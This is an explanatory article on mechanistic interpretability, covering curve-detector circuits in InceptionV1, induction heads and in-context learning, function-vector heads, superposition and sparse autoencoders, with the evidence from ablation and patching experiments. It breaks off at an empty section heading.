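# Circuits in neural networks and how activation patching tests them

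## What a circuit is, and how the search for circuits began

In research on neural networks, a circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as detecting curves in an image or supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. The claim implies that this part produces the behaviour and that the rest of the network matters little for it. Researchers test this by changing a value inside the network as it runs and measuring how the output changes. Their main tool is activation patching, which replaces one internal value with the value the network computed at the same place on a different input.

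The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. It began with image classifiers and moved in 2021 to language models, which predict the next piece of a text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues still call finding human-understandable circuits a central goal of the field. They trained language models with most of the connections set to zero so that there would be fewer to trace.

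### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer before it computed, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In many image networks that function is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$a = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

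Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant, and the result $a$ is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network does its task well. The weights then stay fixed, while activations change with every input. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what any of them is for. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the image models known as convolutional neural networks, Chris Olah compared this to reading a program in which every variable has lost its definition. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons means nothing until one knows what each neuron responds to. The first layer is the only exception, because its inputs are pixels. In every other layer, one has to understand the neurons before the weights. *Visualizing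 Weights*, a later article from the same project, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, which requires inventing variable names for its registers.

### Three speculative claims

The research programme got its manifesto in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study. The team worked at OpenAI, mostly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. It rested the programme on three claims:

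- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often the combination is just one neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit in this sense is a subgraph of the network: a set of features plus the weighted connections between them, often with fewer than a dozen features.
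- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The authors call this universality.

The essay calls all three claims speculative. It cites Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The essay considers a strong position worth stating even at the risk of a similar error.

Circuits research depended more on the claim about features than on universality. Olah and colleagues offered only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen a couple of low-level features, curve detectors among them, in several image models, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They thought circuits research could survive without universality, though it would then have to concentrate on a few important models instead of building a general catalogue. Other researchers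 disputed the claim about features, arguing that image networks respond mainly to texture and that people had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. There were also known exceptions, such as a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which is one reason the claim is stated in terms of directions and not simply neurons. In his talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers.

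### The case of the curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, for *Curve Detectors* (2020). Each neuron prefers a curve at a different angle. The researchers wanted to give the sceptics something specific to dispute. Curves made a good test because they fall between edges, which almost everyone agreed that image networks detect, and features such as ears and faces, which people did not agree on.

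The paper carefully separates several claims that "this neuron detects curves" can make, and no single experiment tests them all. It can mean that the neuron responds to the curve itself rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. It may also mean that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, or that it responds only to curves. A further claim is that the whole family of curve neurons covers every orientation.

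One method, feature visualisation, adjusts an image step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for varied images. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so this is causal evidence about what drives the neuron. But the method only tests extreme activations, and a neuron might behave quite differently on ordinary pictures.

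Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand for one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, without seeing the activations. He drew the crops from across the whole range of activation. The crops that activated the neuron most strongly were curves at the expected angle, and weaker activations went with flatter or tilted curves. Strong activations are rare, however. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and most of the crops that Cammarata would have labelled as curves fall where it fires weakly or not at all. The authors therefore weighted each activation level by both its size and its frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output, which is fairly modest for the best-studied neurons in the model. The authors attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors and noise, and they found faint curves in many of the crops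 that Cammarata had marked as unrelated.

Simple computer-drawn curves gave cleaner results, pushing the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Sharp angles activated them less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's rose. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change an activation by several standard deviations.

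They also showed gaps, a few orientations to which none of the ten neurons responded well. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. The autoencoder revealed additional curve features at several of the missing orientations, and it split one of the two-angle neurons mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover two-angle feature. The ten neurons do detect curves, but they were an incomplete list of the network's curve features.

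### Reading the weights, and writing them

Once the team knew what the neurons respond to, they could study how the network computes those responses. A convolutional network applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid connecting an early curve detector in the previous layer to a full curve detector in 3b is five by five. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, a positive weight there raises the later neuron's activation and a negative weight lowers it.

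Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights between an early and a later curve detector with the same orientation trace the shape of the curve. At each point along the curve, the later neuron adds up evidence for a small curve running in the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line. For a curve detector at a different angle, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match. This early result was striking because the weights are raw numbers from training, yet they form a recognisable method for finding curves. The picture is slightly simplified, since the grids of weights combine two successive steps of the network and leave out a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

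Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then tested their understanding of the curve circuit by rebuilding it. One author set the weights of a new network without consulting the original's, using only the team's account of the algorithm. In that account, simple edge filters combine into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curve detectors. Olah described the tool as a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, puts the size at roughly 50,000 parameters. He notes that the job was manageable because so many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which he estimates cuts the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

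The artificial neurons respond to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as those in the original network do, but they handle colours and textures less well. The described algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, but it leaves out something the original network does. A working copy also does not prove that the original works the same way, because two different calculations can give the same results on every drawing tested.

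### Why researchers intervene

Many of the images that make neuron 3b:379 fire most strongly are pictures of clocks, but the neuron is responding to their curved rims. The researchers found this by multiplying each earlier activation by its weight, which shows what in the image raised the neuron's total. This ruled out the possibility that the neuron is a clock detector, as the top images alone might suggest.

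Strongly activating images can show what a neuron responds to, but not whether it matters to the network's final answer. A neuron could fire reliably for curves while later layers ignored it, or while other neurons supplied the same information. Weights help more, since they show where a neuron's output goes and how strong each connection is. But a connection's contribution on a given input also depends on which neurons are firing and on all the other routes to the same place.

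Researchers can test whether a component affects a network's output by ablating it, which means removing its contribution while the rest of the network runs as before, and comparing the new output with the original. The simplest ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Other ablations replace it with the component's average activation or its activation on another input, and this last method overlaps with patching. If the output changes, the component was affecting it. An unchanged output is harder to interpret because another part of the network may perform the same function.

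In an example from the early project, InceptionV1 processes dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other over several layers before later neurons merge them. If this reading of the weights is correct, removing a right-facing detector should hurt the network's performance on animals that face right. Olah reported that the network misclassified such animals when the right-facing head-and-neck detector was removed. Olah and colleagues had argued that circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of an edit.

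### Following a sentence through a transformer

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and most later work on circuits is about transformers. A good continuation of the unfinished sentence "Keep the idea in" is "mind".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. This text has four. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every later component reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything components have added.

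Each layer then applies its attention heads, followed by an MLP block. The heads move information between positions. At "in", a head compares a query computed from that position with a key computed from each position up to and including it, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. If it puts most of the weight on "Keep", it copies some information about "Keep" into the residual stream at "in". The MLP block is a set of neurons much like the ones described above, and it works on each position separately. In this example it could use the combination of "Keep" and "in", now both present at the last position, to add a vector that favours "mind".

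After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. If "mind" has the highest logit, it is the model's top prediction.

### The transformer as a sum of paths

The image project's habit of naming neurons and then reading weights did not carry over easily. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started again from the smallest models they could make, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks at all. Their main tool comes from the fact that components only ever add to the residual stream. Because of that, one can multiply the model out, like brackets in algebra, into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits. For a model with one layer of heads, and leaving aside some normalisation, the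 logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. The matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ determine what the head copies and how it writes it.

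The term before the plus sign is the direct path, which bypasses every head. It depends only on the current token, so it can at most learn which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term passes through exactly one head, and one can study where that head attends separately from how the attended token affects the logits.

That split leads to a predictable mistake. Suppose a single head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and the logit of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it attends back to "keep", and its effect on the logits then depends only on "keep". It must therefore also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models and could identify them directly from the weights.

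The terms are readable, but they can be too large to take in. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects on the logits has about 2.5 billion entries. MLP blocks are a worse obstacle because their neurons apply a non-linear function, so the terms can't be multiplied out through them. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls its lack of progress on them a major weakness.

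A two-layer model also has paths that run through two heads in a row, and the researchers used ablation to test whether these mattered. They first ran the model and saved every head's attention pattern. They then ran it again with those patterns held fixed and every head's output replaced by zero, which leaves only the direct path, and recorded what each head would have written. In the next run they put the recorded outputs in place of the zeros, which restores the paths through a single head. Repeating this step restores the paths through two heads. The change in prediction error from one run to the next measures how much each kind of path contributes. Paths that carry information through two heads added little.

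Because that result depends on holding the attention patterns fixed, it leaves out any case in which a first-layer head changes where a second-layer head attends. In these models, that was the main way heads worked together. It produced what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it.

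## Induction heads and the evidence for them

Induction heads follow a rule that researchers write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. The rule works for any A and B, so a model can apply it to a surname that was not in its training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads account for most of what large language models learn from their prompts. This is a strong claim about such a simple circuit, and the team called its evidence preliminary and indirect. Later work has supported part of the claim and narrowed the rest.

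### How two heads copy a token

The query-key part of an attention head determines where it attends, and the output-value part determines what it writes into the residual stream. An induction circuit needs a head in an early layer and another in a later layer. The early head changes the keys that the later head compares with its queries.

Suppose a story mentions "The Dursleys" twice, and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". At the second "urs", the circuit predicts "leys" as follows:

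1. At the first "leys", the early head attended one position back and copied information about "urs" into the residual stream. Researchers call this a previous-token head. The position now holds the token "leys" together with a record that it follows "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the later head, which is the induction head proper, computes a query from the current token.
3. The head compares this query with the keys. Because the keys include what the previous-token head wrote, the best match is the position that follows the earlier "urs", which is the first "leys".
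4. The output-value part copies "leys" from that position and raises its logit.

The algebra shows why this takes two layers. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let $M$ be the matrix by which the previous-token head copies information. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the induction head at the second A gives B's position the score

$$s = (W_Q e_A)^\top W_K (e_B + M e_A) = e_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_B \;+\; e_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K M\, e_A$$

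The first term depends only on which tokens A and B are. The second compares the current token with the token before B, and training can shape the matrices so that this term is large when those two tokens match. A one-layer model lacks the second term because no earlier head has written anything for its keys to use. Its heads can't take account of what came before B, so induction heads never form.

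Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another way to build the circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this version, an early head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the simpler account in a comment published with the paper. In a two-layer model, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and compared the result with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating it. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Matching two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

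### Two scores, and two meanings of learning

In large models with MLP blocks, the team could not read the circuit off the weights. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. It must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise that token's logit. Random tokens rule out help from ordinary word habits. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a typical score for the attention half of the definition. If a block of $N$ tokens appears twice, the score is

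$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. The score says nothing about how much the head matters on ordinary text.

Much of the later dispute depends on how "in-context learning" is defined. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few solved examples of a task and the model solves a new case. Olsson and colleagues used it more broadly, for the fact that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this with loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Their score compares the average loss at the 500th token with the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, the model typically gives the right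 token about one and a half times the probability there.

### Six arguments from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and others were large models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training and 14 or 15 of each large one.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. The team calls this transition the phase change. It did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the team trained small models only on books.

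The kinds of tokens whose predictions changed also fit the explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", which would lead an induction head to predict "Dursley" again.

All this is correlation, so the team also changed the architecture. In the "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

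$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This lets a head match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier head. If induction heads produce the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and it did. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed the jump earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models.

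The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. The researchers held each model's attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and set one head's output to zero. In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easy to interpret because the logits in such models are nearly a sum of separate paths. The direct path carries no information from earlier tokens, so the in-context learning has to come from the heads. As in the earlier work, fixing the patterns hides any influence a head has on where later heads attend, which is the entire function of a previous-token head.

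MLP blocks make ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head can disturb the neurons that normally receive its output, even if that output wasn't useful for the task. A neuron may also use input from two heads but need only one, so that removing either does little. The team therefore treats its ablations of models with MLP blocks as only suggestive. It did not ablate the large models, partly because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model does.

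For the large models, the paper relies more on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. At the colons, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads follow the same rule but match more loosely, so that A need only resemble its earlier counterpart. The known mechanism could do this if its keys and queries represented meanings instead of exact tokens, but the team could not trace that in the weights.

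Their last argument is that the measurements look alike in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same. The team rated how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads supply the *majority* of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
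| Smeared keys shift the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation reduces the learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No rating |
| The heads also match abstract patterns | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should produce learning | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Small and large models look alike | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

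The team rated the evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute to *some* in-context learning. A head that copies useful earlier text must help at least when it does so.

### Whether the timing shows a cause

Over 75% of the final in-context learning score appears during the phase change, but induction heads may not account for all of that share, because something else could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would be one result, and a large model has many more heads to combine in other ways.

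The smeared-key experiment counts against this for very small models. A one-layer model has no earlier heads to combine with, yet the jump still occurs when its keys are smeared. But smeared keys could also help with any calculation that uses neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not completely isolate induction. The authors also rate its evidence for large models as weak.

Another problem is that the large models have only about 15 snapshots across all of training, so unrelated changes can easily fall between the same two snapshots.

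After the phase change, the score stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The underlying mechanism may still differ. Models keep improving at the 50th token, so to keep the same gap at the 500th they must predict harder tokens there, perhaps by new means. Large models also gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. Olsson and colleagues are therefore more confident that their claim holds at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

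*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows whether a behaviour depends on that head at that stage of training. It does not show that the ability developed because the head formed. To test that, researchers have to intervene while the model is learning.

### Intervening during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. Since the researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, the model could not memorise them. At first it learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Then its loss fell suddenly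 to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

To find out why the change was so sudden, the researchers fixed chosen activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. This gives the model a finished piece of the circuit from the start and leaves it to learn the rest. They identified three interacting pieces:

- the previous-token head's work of attending one position back and copying what it finds
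- the match between the induction head's query and the right key
- the copying of the label to the output

When researchers supplied everything except the copying, the model learned to copy smoothly, with no sudden drop in loss. Learning was also nearly smooth when the model had to learn only the match. The sudden drop returned when the model had to learn the whole matching operation, including the previous-token head.

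A toy calculation in the paper shows how parts that are learned smoothly can produce a sudden jump. Suppose the output is a product $abc$ and training has to learn all three factors. While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, changing $a$ hardly affects the product, and the same holds for the other factors, so training gets little signal for improving any of them. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the learning of the others. The parts of the induction circuit are therefore enough to produce a phase change without an outside trigger. The account also fits what happened when the data changed. More kinds of character delayed the matching step, and more possible labels delayed the copying step.

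This is good causal evidence about how the circuit forms, but the researchers designed the task to require that circuit. Ordinary text gives a model many other ways to use context, so the experiment can't show what share of in-context learning on such text comes from induction heads.

The experiment also showed a weakness in ablating one head at a time. Removing the strongest of the second layer's eight heads lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head barely changed it. Yet the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy with all the others in its layer switched off. The weaker heads could together make up for its loss, so a small effect from ablating one head can mean that other heads are doing the same work.

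*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a language model trained on ordinary text predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. The five heads with clear induction behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the improvement. Removing a larger group of heads, which the researchers had chosen from the weights alone, eliminated virtually all of it. Most of the extra heads had almost no effect when removed individually.

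*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. Removing the induction head impaired copying significantly more in three models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Backup heads are common, so the GPT-2 result is poor evidence that induction heads don't matter there. The study also found that removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head, so attention heads may not be the whole mechanism, even for copying.

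### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Work on function vectors offered a rival explanation of few-shot learning. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, that researchers extract from the outputs of certain attention heads. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model can often still do the task.

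To find the heads that carry it, researchers shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer teach the task. They then replace one head's activation with its average over intact prompts for the task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting gain in the model's output for the right answer:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average activation for task $t$, and $y$ is the right answer. This is activation patching using an average instead of a value from a single run. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most influential heads attend strongly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but several of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

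Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads still had high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing many heads with high induction scores will probably remove some function-vector heads as well.

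Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and sparing the top induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads under this control hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads hurt it a lot, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

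The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the advantage at later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two teams used "in-context learning" to mean different things. That does not explain why, below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that neither kind of head affected the later-token advantage much more than random heads did. Olsson and colleagues got their clearest results in small models, but those models had no MLP blocks and the ablation method was different.

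The comparison on few-shot tasks somewhat favours function-vector heads. They are chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are chosen only for where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate sets of tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which removes the most obvious circularity. But heads shown to affect some few-shot tasks are still likely to affect others. This advantage less easily explains why the remaining induction heads have almost no effect in larger models.

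Induction heads may nevertheless help few-shot learning develop. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, and the researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

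Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more powerful function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage, which counts against this alternative. The stepping-stone account, in turn, doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

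### What remains of the original claim

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has the strongest support in the small attention-only models where it began, and when in-context learning is measured broadly, as the benefit of a longer context. Removing induction heads from larger models also weakens that benefit. But there is no good evidence that they account for most few-shot learning in those models, and ablations now suggest that function-vector heads contribute more.

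Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. They also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain why the two measures disagree. When they removed the 9% of heads with the highest function-vector scores, prediction got worse early in the text and the damage then levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A score that subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels any damage common to both, so it captures the damage from removing induction heads but misses much of the damage from removing function-vector heads. In the conventionally trained model, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text.

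The balance also depends on how a model gets its layers. One of the three models began with four layers and grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers. Another applied the same block of layers twice. Both relied on induction heads more than the conventional model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for later tokens. In the model that grew, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four original heads, and ten of the twelve came from two that were already strong induction heads before the first duplication.

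## Choosing the units of a circuit

The experiments on induction heads treat a whole attention head as one unit. Researchers can also build circuits from MLP blocks, single neurons or learned features, and the choice affects how much they can claim when an intervention works.

Heads and MLP blocks are the coarsest units. The architecture, not the researcher, defines them, and there are few enough to test one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. If removing a head changes the answer, the head matters for that answer, but the experiment doesn't show what the head contributed. A head can also do more than one thing. For example, many function-vector heads also score highly for induction. Removing an MLP block reveals even less, because each block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons.

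A neuron is also part of the network as trained, but its activation is a single number, and it always writes to the residual stream along the same line. If it responds to only one thing, an intervention on it supports a much narrower claim, for example that the model's answer depended on detecting a colour word.

Learned features are meant for networks whose neurons respond to more than one thing. A second network extracts these features from the first network's activations. They can support equally narrow claims, but only if the original network computes with them. Feature faithfulness is the extent to which the original network computes with the extracted features.

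### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

"Zoom In" described a circuit that seemed to show why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from their windows, bodies and wheels. This neuron's connections spread over several neurons in the next layer that appeared to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons to save room, which they called superposition. Later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs because the two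 rarely appear in the same place.

The term now has a more general definition. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, superposition occurs when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, which it does with three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

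$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, the results are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, each is read at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and all three results are 0.

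The scheme therefore depends on the features rarely occurring together. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.7% of inputs. The scheme also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the second neuron goes up for the second feature and down for the third, even if the two features are unrelated.

A larger layer, with a thousand dimensions for example, can hold many more than a thousand features with little interference between any two, because two random directions in it typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in magnitude. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks learned arrangements like the triangle above.

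A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are orthogonal. A researcher only needs to rotate the axes to separate them. Superposition is harder to undo because there are more features than axes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

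Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover features from superposition. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from the network, turns it into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the loss

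$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's direction at 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions. Some later versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to be active at a time.

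This loss doesn't measure how the network uses $x$, so training can produce the wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions and computes with each separately. An SAE with one feature for each has a penalty of $2\lambda$ on a red square. With a single "red square" feature pointing between them, the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, for the same reconstruction. If red squares are common enough, training favours the combined feature, although the network never computes with it as a unit.

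The reconstruction is also never perfect in practice. The error $x - \hat{x}$ is part of what the network computed, but no feature describes it. Leaving this error out of a circuit of SAE features changes the model. Adding it back in avoids that, but the circuit then contains an unexplained part that may be important.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that inserting sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into a language model damaged its predictions much more than most people realised. He estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into its residual stream usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, which could increase the damage.

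Papers often obscured this by reporting the share of the loss "recovered" compared with setting the activations to zero. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the SAE, the SAE has recovered 97% of the loss. The percentage is this high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison, yet a 0.2 increase in loss can undo a great deal of training. Leo Gao, who also works on SAEs, replied that he basically agreed, but he wanted researchers to judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features as well. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was hard to convert the loss increase into compute reliably and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

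### Whether the features belong to the network

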